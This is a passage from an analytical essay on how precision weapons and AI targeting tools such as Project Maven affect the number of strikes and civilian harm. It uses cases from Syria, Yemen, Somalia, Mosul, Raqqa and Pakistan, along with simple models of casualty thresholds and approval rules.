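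Software might also have caught the error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site. According to Semafor, human reviewers would have examined the targets one or two days before the strike and could have sent any suspicious one for automated comparison with older images. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. A reviewer with only the old record had little reason to be suspicious, so a check that depended on suspicion was likely to fail. Running the comparison on every target would remove that weakness.

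The military has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. But it cannot correct the official database, so later planners may still rely on a wrong entry. Nobody has published figures on how many errors the new checks catch.

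### The van at Barisha

Even with up-to-date data, a detector can find an object correctly without revealing who is inside. In October 2019 American forces raided a compound at Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. American aircraft fired on a nearby van during the raid. NPR later reported that the men in it were civilians on their way home. Two of them died and a third was badly wounded. The military said the van had appeared to be a threat.

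Finding the van was easier than judging why it was there. The reason mattered more, but a picture of a van on a road at night contains little evidence about it. The example of the 10,000 vehicles leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that someone knows which 100 are hostile. In practice, developers have to train and test the software on examples that people have labelled. If analysts labelled vehicles as hostile for driving towards soldiers, the software may learn the same mistake and still score 95% on the test.

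Soldiers can easily mistake innocent behaviour for a threat. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties by firing on people or vehicles that seemed threatening at checkpoints and around convoys. Many drivers had not noticed the soldiers' signals through the dust, and some took a green warning laser as permission to proceed. Better recognition software would have confirmed that a car was still approaching, but not that its driver had missed or misunderstood the signal. To change what drivers do, Lewis and Ilachinski recommend clearer signs, rumble strips and telling local people in advance what to expect. They also note that forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, and that civilian harm then rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

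### Accurate bombs in Yemen

All the gains described so far depend on the attacker wanting to avoid killing civilians. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2015, using modern aircraft and guided bombs from American and British manufacturers. That August its aircraft destroyed cranes at the port of Hodeidah, through which much of the country's food arrived. In 2017 a United Nations panel reported that it had investigated ten coalition air strikes and found no evidence of a legitimate military target in eight of them. The coalition denied that it aimed at civilians.

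Accuracy made attacks like the one on the port more destructive. An unguided bomb might have missed a crane and landed in the water. Losing the cranes harmed people far from the harbour who depended on imported food.

Information meant to protect civilian sites can fail for the same reason. Aid organisations give armed forces the coordinates of their hospitals so that pilots will avoid them, and CNA cites the coalition's many attacks on humanitarian sites as evidence that this process often works poorly. In August 2016 the coalition bombed a hospital at Abs supported by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 19 people, although the charity said it had shared the location with all sides. Better software for reading such lists would help a careless air force avoid hospitals, but it would also help an air force that wanted to attack them.

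Some of the coalition's worst strikes seem to have been mistakes. After its aircraft killed about 140 people at a funeral in Sanaa in October 2016, the coalition's own investigators blamed wrong information from Yemeni officers on its side about who was in the hall. Two months later the Obama administration halted a sale of guidance kits to Saudi Arabia because of flaws in how the coalition chose its targets. The kits make bombs more accurate but could not correct false information about a target. The Trump administration approved the sale the following year.

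## How faster targeting increases the number of strikes

During the 2019 raid at Barisha, American crews kept most of their cameras on the compound, and human observers missed a van. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's detection software picked it up and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The attack killed two men, who would probably have driven home if the detector had been weaker. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

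Better detection can lead to strikes that nobody would otherwise have made, and the people killed in them should be counted when assessing AI in targeting. People who argue for its use usually assume that a strike will happen and consider how better information could make it safer.

### When finding targets is the slowest step

An air force has to find a target, review it, and then send an aircraft and a weapon. The slowest step limits the number of strikes. Suppose analysts find 10 targets a day, reviewers can check 40, and the available aircraft can attack 60. The force will make 10 strikes a day, no matter how many bombs it has.

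| | Targets found per day | Targets reviewers can check | Targets aircraft can attack | Strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 10 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Software finds targets | 500 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Software also speeds up review | 500 | 500 | 60 | 60 |

Finding targets is 50 times faster in the second row, but strikes only quadruple because review is now the slowest step. A queue of 460 unchecked targets gives commanders a reason to shorten the review. If they do, strikes rise until the aircraft are fully occupied. Harm per strike would have to fall by 75% to offset the first increase in strikes, and by 83% to offset both.

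If the aircraft had been the slowest step from the start, faster searching would have added no strikes, and planners could have used the longer list to choose targets farther from people's homes.

Software can remove the limit on how quickly analysts can find targets. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that produced 200 target options within seconds during the war in Gaza, work that would once have taken many analysts several weeks. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour during the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

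The claimed rate of 1,000 targets an hour counts targets generated, and far fewer were struck. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A full day at the claimed rate would have produced 24,000 targets, about 24 for every one struck. The hourly figure may describe a peak, but even a much lower rate would have given the aircraft enough targets.

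The same was true when American forces attacked Iran again in July. On 12 July, *CENTCOM* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that about 140 targets had been struck, which software working at the claimed rate could have listed in under nine minutes. By 23 July the attacks had continued for 13 nights in a row (Singh, 2026). At that stage political decisions, aircraft and weapon stocks probably limited the pace of the strikes, so a faster search for targets would have added little.

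Dorsey and Moffett put reported civilian deaths in Iran at around 1,700 by May. Calculating reported civilian deaths per strike would also require a count of strikes by the same forces over the same dates.

### Permission to attack

The law does little to limit the extra strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) sets out an argument, developed with fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany, that the law of armed conflict forbids some attacks and permits others but never requires a force to attack a lawful target. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes because commanders held back for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find or reach them.

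Decision-support systems weaken the last of these restraints. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a process led by human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. That comes to 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many. If a force attacked all of them, harm per strike would have to fall by more than 99% to keep total harm the same.

Each of those attacks could be lawful, since proportionality mainly limits single attacks and not their total. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between parties who hate each other. Moral and practical reasons for holding back are weak in such wars, so restraint depends more on a lack of capacity.

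Dorsey and Moffett make the harsher claim that software also widens the category of things an army treats as targets. A car that moves oddly may become a target, and so may a building that houses both civilians and suspected militants. If they are right, the extra targets are more doubtful than the old ones, and harm per strike rises along with the number of strikes.

Shereshevsky describes the restraint argument as theoretical. An experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross gives some reason to doubt that people will attack whatever software proposes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. If commanders behave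 like the participants, some of the extra targets will go unattacked. Shereshevsky warns against relying much on a single study, and an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a war.

Shereshevsky and Shany also suggest changing the law so that strikes relying on these systems would be presumed illegal when civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or lawful only against high-value targets. Lawyers would then have to define a high-value target, and an enemy might respond by placing more of its soldiers among civilians.

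### Accurate strikes that fail

Amos Fox, a former planning officer in the war against ISIS, gives another reason why strikes multiply, one that doesn't depend on AI. A bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still achieve nothing. In March and April 2003, American forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders from the air but killed none of them, and more than 100 bystanders died.

Fox saw the same thing on a much larger scale in Mosul. ISIS fighters had dug tunnels between buildings, so a bomb could wreck the right house while the men inside moved to another one. The Coalition then had to find them and strike again. An American army study of the battle found that shrapnel and direct fire, not blast, drove fighters out of their positions. Fox calls this the *precision paradox*. When an accurate first strike fails, forces repeat it, and each repetition adds to the civilian toll.

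If a force strikes a target until one strike achieves its purpose, and each strike succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* strikes per target on average. If the average harm per strike is *h*, the average harm per target is *h*/*p*. A guided bomb that kills 0.5 civilians on average and works one time in four will kill an average of two civilians per target, four times the figure for a single strike.

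But unguided strikes have to be repeated too. If an unguided bomb kills one civilian on average and works one time in ten, it kills an average of ten civilians per target. A guided bomb would kill more civilians on the same target only if it were less likely to work or killed more civilians each time. Fox's mechanism therefore explains why guided weapons save fewer lives than their hit rates suggest, but not how they could kill more civilians than the bombs they replaced.

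Fox also makes the stronger claim that wars fought with guided weapons cause death and destruction on a similar scale to wars fought without them. The evidence for this is thin. Analysts of the 1991 Gulf War found that one tonne of guided munitions replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones. Fox treats that war as a single data point that later wars did not bear out, but concedes that nobody can refight the battles of Mosul or Raqqa with unguided bombs to compare the results.

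Accuracy can still raise the total if it leads commanders to attack targets they would once have left alone. Airwars documented many strikes around Mosul that targeted lone gunmen or small groups and also killed civilians. The bomb that brought down the building in western Mosul in March 2017 was meant for snipers on the roof. An air force with only unguided bombs would have been unlikely to hit them and might not have tried.

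Heavy use of guided weapons also depletes stockpiles. Fox notes that they made up about 8% of the munitions used in the Gulf War and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When factories cannot replace them fast enough, a force must either slow its campaign or switch to unguided bombs, and switching would raise the harm per strike while the number of strikes is high.

### Somalia before and after Maven

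Project Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes there for years, so its records cover the periods before and after Maven's arrival. Shabibi published a comparison of the two periods in The Intercept in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

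| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

The first three rows give the number of uses, the total harm and the harm per use. If deaths per strike had stayed at the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% from the old rate to keep the toll at 25.

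Strikes that harmed civilians killed about two or three people each in both periods, so the rise in deaths per strike seems to come from a larger share of strikes harming civilians. That share rose from one in seven to one in five, which could easily be chance, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. The growth in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, and nothing in the figures suggests that each strike became much safer.

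The counts are uncertain. US Africa Command said at one point that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. The Intercept's totals for these four years add up to 104 deaths, more than the lower estimate of 91 likely deaths that Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives for the whole campaign, so they probably include incidents that Airwars graded as poorly supported.

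A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, crews there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty dated the surge in strikes to April 2017, just after the designation and about eight months before Maven came into use.

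The change in the rules also makes the comparison less clear, because the "before" period includes those eight months of looser rules. Comparing April to December 2017 with the same number of months afterwards would be better, because the rules would be roughly the same in both periods and the arrival of the software would be the main known difference. The published totals don't break the strikes down that way.

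The rules also seem to have mattered more than the software in later years. American forces made 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 in President Biden's four years, according to figures in Common Dreams. Trump lifted the restrictions again after returning to office, and the number reached 124 in 2025. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reported another 68 by late June 2026. The number of strikes fell and rose with the president in office, although Maven had been introduced before all of these changes. The software may still have made it easier to use the freedom that the rules allowed.

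The early software may also have been too weak to double the number of strikes. Manson's book reports that the detection accuracy of Maven's first models was below 30% in new and uncertain terrain, and at times below 10%. It is unclear whether these figures apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

Shabibi names the rule changes and accepts that they contributed. The article also calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases to draw firm conclusions. The Somalia figures are good evidence against the claim that Maven's arrival made the campaign less deadly, but poor evidence that Maven made it deadlier.

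### Munitions and deaths at Mosul

Records from Mosul show the number of uses in more detail, because Coalition officials gave Airwars monthly figures for the munitions they fired. The table compares these figures with the minimum number of civilians whom local reports accused the Coalition of killing. The June figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Airwars published.

| Month in 2017 | Munitions fired | Alleged civilian deaths | Deaths per 1,000 munitions |
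|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | 1,308 | 238 |
| April | 3,400 | 743 | 219 |
| May | 3,400 | 740 | 218 |
| June | about 4,080 | about 873 | about 214 |
| July | 1,113 | 796 | 715 |

For four months, deaths rose and fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of munitions, and harm per munition barely changed. Airwars found the same pattern in Raqqa, where munitions and likely deaths both fell by 32% between June and July 2017. It concluded that civilian harm in cities depended mainly on the intensity of bombardment and population density.

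The pattern is clear, but heavier fighting could also produce it, because every side fires more. ISIS used mortars and more than 700 car bombs in Mosul, and Iraqi police fired crude rockets into crowded streets. People in a collapsing building often can't tell whose weapon hit it, so some deaths caused by others may be counted as the Coalition's. Airwars recorded between 6,000 and 9,000 alleged deaths for the whole battle and attributed only 1,066 to 1,579 of them to the Coalition, though it thought that estimate was too low.

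July did not fit the pattern, as munitions fell by 73% from June but alleged deaths fell by only 9%. Airwars points to the fierce fighting in the last streets of the Old City and to confusion over who was firing. Some deaths may also have been reported late, if families could not reach the bodies until the shooting stopped.

The Coalition used broadly the same weapons throughout, so even a perfect correlation would not show how many people less accurate weapons would have killed. The monthly figures do suggest that firing fewer munitions would have saved lives, provided that the battle had otherwise gone the same way.

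### Guided and unguided bombs in Syria

Airwars compared the Coalition's air campaign in Iraq and Syria with Russia's in Syria. It estimated that about 95% of Coalition munitions were guided, against perhaps 5% of Russia's. Yet the death tolls were similar. Local monitors held Russia responsible for killing 7,000 or more civilians in Syria, and the highest estimates reached 11,000, while Airwars at the time attributed 6,250 to 9,600 in Iraq and Syria to the Coalition. Airwars argued that precision alone does not reduce civilian harm in crowded cities under heavy fire, and might increase it by making armies overconfident.

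Similar civilian death totals can result from very different numbers of deaths per munition. No reliable count of Russian munitions exists, so each one may have killed more or fewer civilians on average than a Coalition munition did. If Russia dropped twice as many munitions as the Coalition, for example, each one killed about half as many civilians.

Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. Investigators accused Russia and the Syrian government of deliberately attacking hospitals, which would raise their toll whatever bombs they used. Civilians had escape corridors in Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta but not in Mosul and Raqqa. Syrian and Russian jets flew in the same skies, so monitors couldn't always tell which air force had bombed a street.

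The 95% figure also leaves out artillery. The American artillery shells fired at Raqqa appear to have been mostly unguided, and a senior American serviceman said the Marines alone fired 30,000 rounds in five months. Raqqa is therefore a poor test of what guided weapons do.

The comparison shows that an air force can buy guided bombs, try to spare civilians, and still kill many of them, but it cannot establish that guidance made no difference.

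### Care over each strike at Raqqa

The Pentagon asked RAND, a research organisation that often works for it, to find out what had gone wrong at Raqqa. For the resulting study, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots and aid workers, and read thousands of pages of strike logs and casualty assessments, according to the article *Civilian Casualties*.

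RAND judged that the Coalition had obeyed the laws of war in Raqqa, and in some ways had done more than they require, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (Tritten, 2022). Coalition planners had "focused intently on the civilian casualty risk for each strike" but had largely ignored how the bombing as a whole would affect people's lives. Raqqa suffered more structural damage relative to its density than any other Syrian city, and 60% to 80% of it was uninhabitable afterwards.

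RAND estimates that the Coalition most likely killed 774 civilians. The Coalition's own estimate is 178, and Amnesty and Airwars estimate 1,600. The Coalition fired about 21,000 munitions, or one for every 27 munitions per death on RAND's estimate and one for every 13 on the highest. A planner checking strikes one at a time would have seen few that looked alarming, and the process didn't require anyone to add up the deaths across strikes.

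Deaths were only part of the harm. CNN (2022) reported that RAND counted about three damaged structures for every civilian casualty. Families who survived the battle lost their homes, and a rule about deaths per strike gives planners no reason to avoid that.

The number of strikes at Raqqa followed largely from a decision made before the battle. The United States had capped its troops in Syria at 500, though about 2,000 were there by the end. It relied on Kurdish-led fighters, who needed air and artillery support to advance. RAND, as quoted by Fox, wrote that this choice "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population of Raqqa". Better target discrimination would have helped with individual buildings, but the plan would still have required thousands of munitions.

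### If the alternative was heavier bombing

Defenders of precision weapons can accept these figures and still argue that the alternative would have been worse. ISIS held Raqqa and Mosul, and governments were determined to take them back. The same battles might have needed many times the tonnage if they had been fought with the bombs of 1991. Lolita Baldor reported that when RAND's study came out, the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said no other military worked as hard to limit civilian harm, but admitted that American forces still caused it.

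The reply is strong if the battle would have happened anyway, fought the same way against the same number of targets. Then only harm per target matters, and guided weapons very probably reduce it. The reply is much weaker if precision affected the decision to fight from the air. In Kosovo in 1999, political sensitivities ruled out a land war, and NATO fought almost entirely with aircraft. If its governments had thought bombing would be much bloodier, they might have sent troops, negotiated or stayed out. At Raqqa, the realistic alternatives included not only cruder bombs but also more American soldiers on the ground and a slower siege that left civilians a way out.

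Shereshevsky leaves the same question open for AI. In a city battle between bitter enemies, an army without decision-support systems might destroy much less, or it might attack as many targets as its analysts could find.

For a system like Maven, it would be most useful to compare units that received it at different times but worked under the same rules. Iraq and Syria can't serve as comparisons for Somalia, because by Manson's account the software reached all three countries in the same month. The Pentagon would know which units within each country used it first. Investigators who didn't know which units had the software could then count all the civilian harm in each unit's area every month, including damage to homes. They would also have to record what each unit achieved, because the defenders' claim is about the harm done in reaching a given military result.

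If an army took the same ground with fewer civilian deaths, that would support the defenders, even if the number of strikes rose. If strikes and deaths both rose and the army advanced no faster, rebound would have outweighed the gain. Neither result would show whether a government would have gone to war without the software. The best evidence on that would be records of the options leaders considered before the bombing began, and of how many civilians advisers told them each would kill.

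## How approval rules decide whether a more accurate weapon saves lives

Before an air strike, planners estimate how many civilians it will kill. Many armed forces set a *casualty threshold*, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval or does not go ahead. A more accurate weapon lowers these estimates, so some targets that were over the threshold fall below it. If the threshold stays the same, the weapon can reduce the expected civilian deaths from attacking each target but still raise the total number of civilians killed, because more strikes go ahead.

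### Halving the harm at 100 targets

Suppose an air force has 100 candidate targets, with expected civilian deaths spread evenly from 0 to 20, and attacks only those below a threshold of 5. It attacks 25 targets, which average 2.5 expected deaths each, or about 62 in all.

The air force then buys a bomb that halves the expected deaths at every target. Expected deaths now range from 0 to 10 per target, so 50 targets fall below 5. These also average 2.5 deaths each, for a total of 125. The original 25 targets account for 31 of those deaths. The other 94 come from 25 targets that the air force would not have struck with the old bomb.

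If commanders also halve the threshold, to 2.5, only the original 25 targets qualify and about 31 civilians die. The bomb can therefore double or halve civilian deaths, depending on the approval rule.

The table keeps the threshold at 5 and improves the bomb further.

| Cut in expected deaths at every target | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 62 | 2.5 |
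| 50% | 50 | 125 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

The toll rises until all 100 targets qualify, then starts to fall. It returns to 62 only when the bomb has cut expected deaths by about 94%. Harm per strike stays at 2.5 in the first three rows, so an investigator who looked only at that figure would conclude that the new bomb had made no difference.

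As long as some targets remain above the threshold, the total follows a simple formula. If *T* is the threshold and *M* is the highest expected toll on the list, the air force makes 100 × *T*/*M* strikes with an average of *T*/2 deaths each, so

total deaths = 50 × *T*² / *M*.

Halving *M* doubles the deaths, and doubling *T* quadruples them. With the original bomb, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 would increase the toll from 62 to 250. If the more accurate bomb halves *M*, commanders can keep the toll at 62 by lowering the threshold from 5 to about 3.5. They could then attack 35 targets instead of 25 without killing more civilians.

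### Targets just above the threshold

These results depend on where the targets are. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 targets are in open country, with one expected civilian death each, and 50 are in towns, with 16 each. With a threshold of 5, the air force attacks only the targets in open country and kills 50 civilians. The new bomb halves the expected deaths per target, but the 8 expected at each town target still exceed the threshold, so the air force attacks the same 50 targets and kills 25 civilians.

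If each town target started at 8 expected deaths instead of 16, the new bomb would lower that to 4, all the town targets would qualify, and the toll would rise from 50 to 225.

A bomb that halves the harm therefore saves lives only if the old bomb's expected deaths, in total, were lower at the newly permitted targets than at those already permitted. Planners could check this before a new weapon enters service, because they have estimates for the targets they turned down. Armed forces seldom publish lists of the strikes they rejected, so outsiders can't check it themselves.

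Real approval rules are less mechanical. American forces have used a *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, which commanders adjust from one operation to another, and lawyers also review strikes. Proportionality still requires weighing the expected deaths against the value of the particular target. If commanders use the cutoff in place of that weighing, they allow as many expected deaths for a lone gunman as for a headquarters. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research centre, warns that numerical considerations often overshadow humanitarian ones, and that the speed and scale of AI decision-support systems could make this worse.

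A threshold also limits only the deaths that planners expect. The American inquiry into the building collapse in western Mosul in March 2017 found that nobody in the Coalition had known civilians were inside, so even a threshold of one death might have allowed the strike. More accurate weapons can make this problem worse, because a smaller bomb lowers the expected deaths among neighbours but does little to protect a family in the basement of the target building. Better collateral damage estimates would make the same threshold stricter in practice.

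### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a stricter rule concerns American drone strikes in Pakistan. In May 2013 President Obama announced new conditions for strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials needed near certainty that they had identified the target and that no civilians would be harmed. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", allowed for some civilian deaths. It also allowed strikes on people whose behaviour looked like terrorist activity, such as young men doing jumping jacks at an apparent training camp.

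The new standard amounted to a casualty threshold close to zero. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated its effect using a database of strikes from 2002 to 2019 kept by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation. For each strike, they took the midpoint of the lowest and highest reported civilian deaths, then added up these midpoints by month.

They then used a *regression discontinuity design*, which fits one trend line to the months before a rule changed and another to the months after, and measures the gap between the lines at the date of the change. If nothing else changed suddenly at that date, the gap is the effect of the rule change.

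Officials had begun applying the standard well before Obama announced it, so the researchers had to estimate when it took effect. They chose July 2011, almost two years before the speech, based on interviews with people who had worked on the policy and a statistical search for a break in the data. They found that civilian deaths then fell by about 12 a month and about two per strike, while the share of the dead who were reported as militants rose by about 20 percentage points.

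The table divides their totals into three periods.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

Strikes per month and civilian deaths per strike both fell. Strikes dropped from about 5.2 a month before July 2011 to 3.2 afterwards. At the old rate of deaths per strike, that would have reduced civilian deaths from about 12 a month to about 7, but they fell to 1.7.

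The researchers also estimated that the standard had prevented 320 deaths. For each later strike, they repeatedly drew a death toll at random from the strikes made earlier in Obama's presidency, and compared the average with the actual toll. A rougher calculation from the table gives a similar figure, 295. At the old rate, the 167 strikes after July 2011 would have killed about 385 civilians, rather than the recorded 90.

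### How much of the drop was the rule

The fall in deaths per strike is probably too large for errors in the press reports behind the database to explain all of it, but it is less certain how much of the fall the standard caused.

The choice of July 2011 is one reason for doubt. The interviews suggested a date 18 to 30 months before the speech, and the statistical search then produced a month in which civilian deaths dropped sharply. Testing for a gap at that same month makes a chance drop look more significant than it is. Raman and colleagues tried every month from October 2010 to May 2013 and found the strongest result at July 2011, but this test uses the same data, so it doesn't remove the problem. They acknowledge the true date is unknown.

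The size of the drop also depends on the period analysed. The estimate of 12 a month uses the 22 months on either side of the cutoff, and widening the window to 48 months reduces it to 8.5. Under the study's more cautious error calculations, the probability of seeing gaps this large by chance is 7% and 14%, both above the usual limit of 5%. When the researchers analysed strikes individually instead of by month, they found no significant jump at the cutoff, although the standard applied to each strike. The study's text also gives the number of strikes as 351, while its summary figures add up to 430.

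Drones were also improving, many of the most wanted militants were already dead, and those left may have altered their behaviour. The statistical search placed the break between May and August 2011. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan that May, and relations between the American and Pakistani governments then deteriorated. The researchers reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff, as they would expect if a shortage of targets or a political dispute explained the result.

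That answers part of the objection, since a gradual improvement in technology would not produce a sudden drop. But in noisy monthly data, a steep decline is hard to tell from a sudden drop. The table is consistent with either, because deaths per strike fell by two-thirds in July 2011 and then by more than four-fifths after the speech. The usual remedy is to compare the results with those from a place where the rule did not change. Afghanistan was the only candidate, and the data for it were not good enough.

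The estimate of 320 deaths averted assumes that without the standard, later strikes would have been as deadly as earlier ones. If better drones would have saved some of those people anyway, the estimate is too high. But it also leaves out any strikes that the standard prevented, which makes it too low. The study supports the view that a strict threshold lets an air force get the benefits of a precise weapon, though 12 deaths a month is better treated as the upper end of a range.

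The number of strikes was stable at the cutoff, although a lower threshold means fewer strikes in the example of the 100 targets. A drone can circle for hours, so a crew that may not fire while a family is nearby can wait until the target drives off alone. The same target then passes a much stricter test, but the strike happens later.

A comparison of Yemen and Syria also suggests that rules matter. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, an article on a political science blog, notes that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets in Syria, where they flew under American intelligence, targeting rules and operational control, than in Yemen, where they did not. Both air forces had access to precision weapons in both wars, but their governments' aims differed, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The article also reports that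 attacks on civilians in Yemen declined for a time after the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi brought more scrutiny of Saudi Arabia, and rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened.

### Wider approval authority at Mosul

In Iraq, by contrast, the Coalition began letting more commanders approve strikes in December 2016, including officers closer to the fighting. The main complaint about strict approval rules was delay. Some strikes took weeks to be approved, and few targets stay in one place that long. Civilians can also die during the wait if the enemy keeps killing people, as ISIS did in Mosul.

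Widening approval authority can lead to more strikes even if the casualty threshold stays the same, because more officers can review requests at once. It may also change how officers apply the threshold, since a commander whose own troops are under fire has a stronger reason to accept a doubtful casualty estimate. But an officer near the front may know the target area better than a general in another city.

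The Mosul figures can't separate these effects. Airwars compared the Coalition's monthly munitions figures with local reports of deaths, but both sets of data start in March 2017, after the change. By then the fighting had also moved from the east of the city into the more crowded west, where more people would have died under any approval process.

The earlier rules did not keep civilians safe either. The 103 strikes that Khan and Gopal investigated in northern Iraq all took place before the change, and about one in five had killed civilians. Senior officers had presumably approved many of these based on estimates that showed little or no risk, and a strict process offers little protection if the information behind it is wrong.

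Before the building collapse in western Mosul, bad weather prevented video surveillance. A general with the same information would probably have approved the bomb too, but a slower process might have given the weather time to clear. The Iraqi troops would have remained under fire from the roof in the meantime.

The added risk to soldiers can be high enough to end a restrictive policy. Raman and colleagues describe how General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded international forces in Afghanistan, introduced an award for "courageous restraint" to encourage soldiers to accept more risk to protect civilians. By their account, the initiative saved more civilians but led to more American casualties, and it failed soon afterwards. The near-certainty standard in Pakistan avoided this problem because no American ground troops depended on the strikes.

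### Approving strikes that software proposes

A threshold's effect also depends on the people who apply it. If they trust software too readily, they may approve targets without checking them, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, based on a close replica of a targeting system in military use. Participants approved strikes less readily when a decision-support system had proposed them than when human analysts had. In effect, they accepted fewer casualties for targets proposed by software, a form of algorithm aversion. Because the participants had relevant experience, the result is more informative than a survey of the general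 public would be.

Researchers often recommend explanations of a machine's advice as a safeguard. In the second experiment, showing participants some of the data behind each recommendation brought their approval of machine-proposed strikes closer to their approval of human-proposed ones. That is good only if the software's targets are as sound as the analysts'. The explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, which might help people spot bad recommendations.

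A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), which drew attention to the experiment, noted that men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that also holds in a real war, two officers with the same rules and information may apply different thresholds, and both may approve strikes more readily after an attack on their own side.

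Another reader saw a conflict with reports from Gaza. The paper itself cites reports that an Israeli system called Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

Both findings could be true. Participants in a study know someone is observing their judgment, and they have no queue of targets to clear. An officer in a war may distrust the software and still approve its suggestions, because commanders expect a certain number of strikes each day. The experiment is good evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they resist it under pressure.

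Other evidence is scarce. In a paper on automation bias in armed forces, Samotin (2026) describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

### Public support for the use of force

Voters and politicians also apply a kind of threshold when they decide whether a military operation is acceptable. If precision makes the public more willing to support attacks, it may lead to wars or campaigns that would not otherwise happen. If it makes the public less tolerant of mistakes, governments may tighten their rules. Survey experiments offer some support for both effects.

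David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin showed Americans descriptions of hypothetical strikes, varying the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon randomly and independently to measure the effect of each. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, respondents preferred strikes with fewer civilian deaths, even when these were less likely to succeed. A weapon that lowers expected deaths should therefore make a strike easier to justify to the public. The type of weapon also affected respondents' preferences when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

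Walsh (2013) argues in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* that precision also raises expectations. People who hear that a weapon is accurate expect it to spare civilians and are less tolerant of attacks that kill civilians. The results of two experiments were consistent with this.

A low forecast of civilian deaths makes force more acceptable before an operation, but reports of deaths afterwards count more heavily against a government that promised precision. The second effect can limit the first only if people learn about the deaths. An American voter who relied on official figures during the battle for Raqqa in 2017 would have known of very few civilian deaths.

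Survey answers are also only a rough guide to policy, because respondents compare strikes already proposed, while governments decide which options to consider. None of these experiments measures how often a leader chooses war because advisers have promised that few civilians will die.

### Low-yield nuclear weapons

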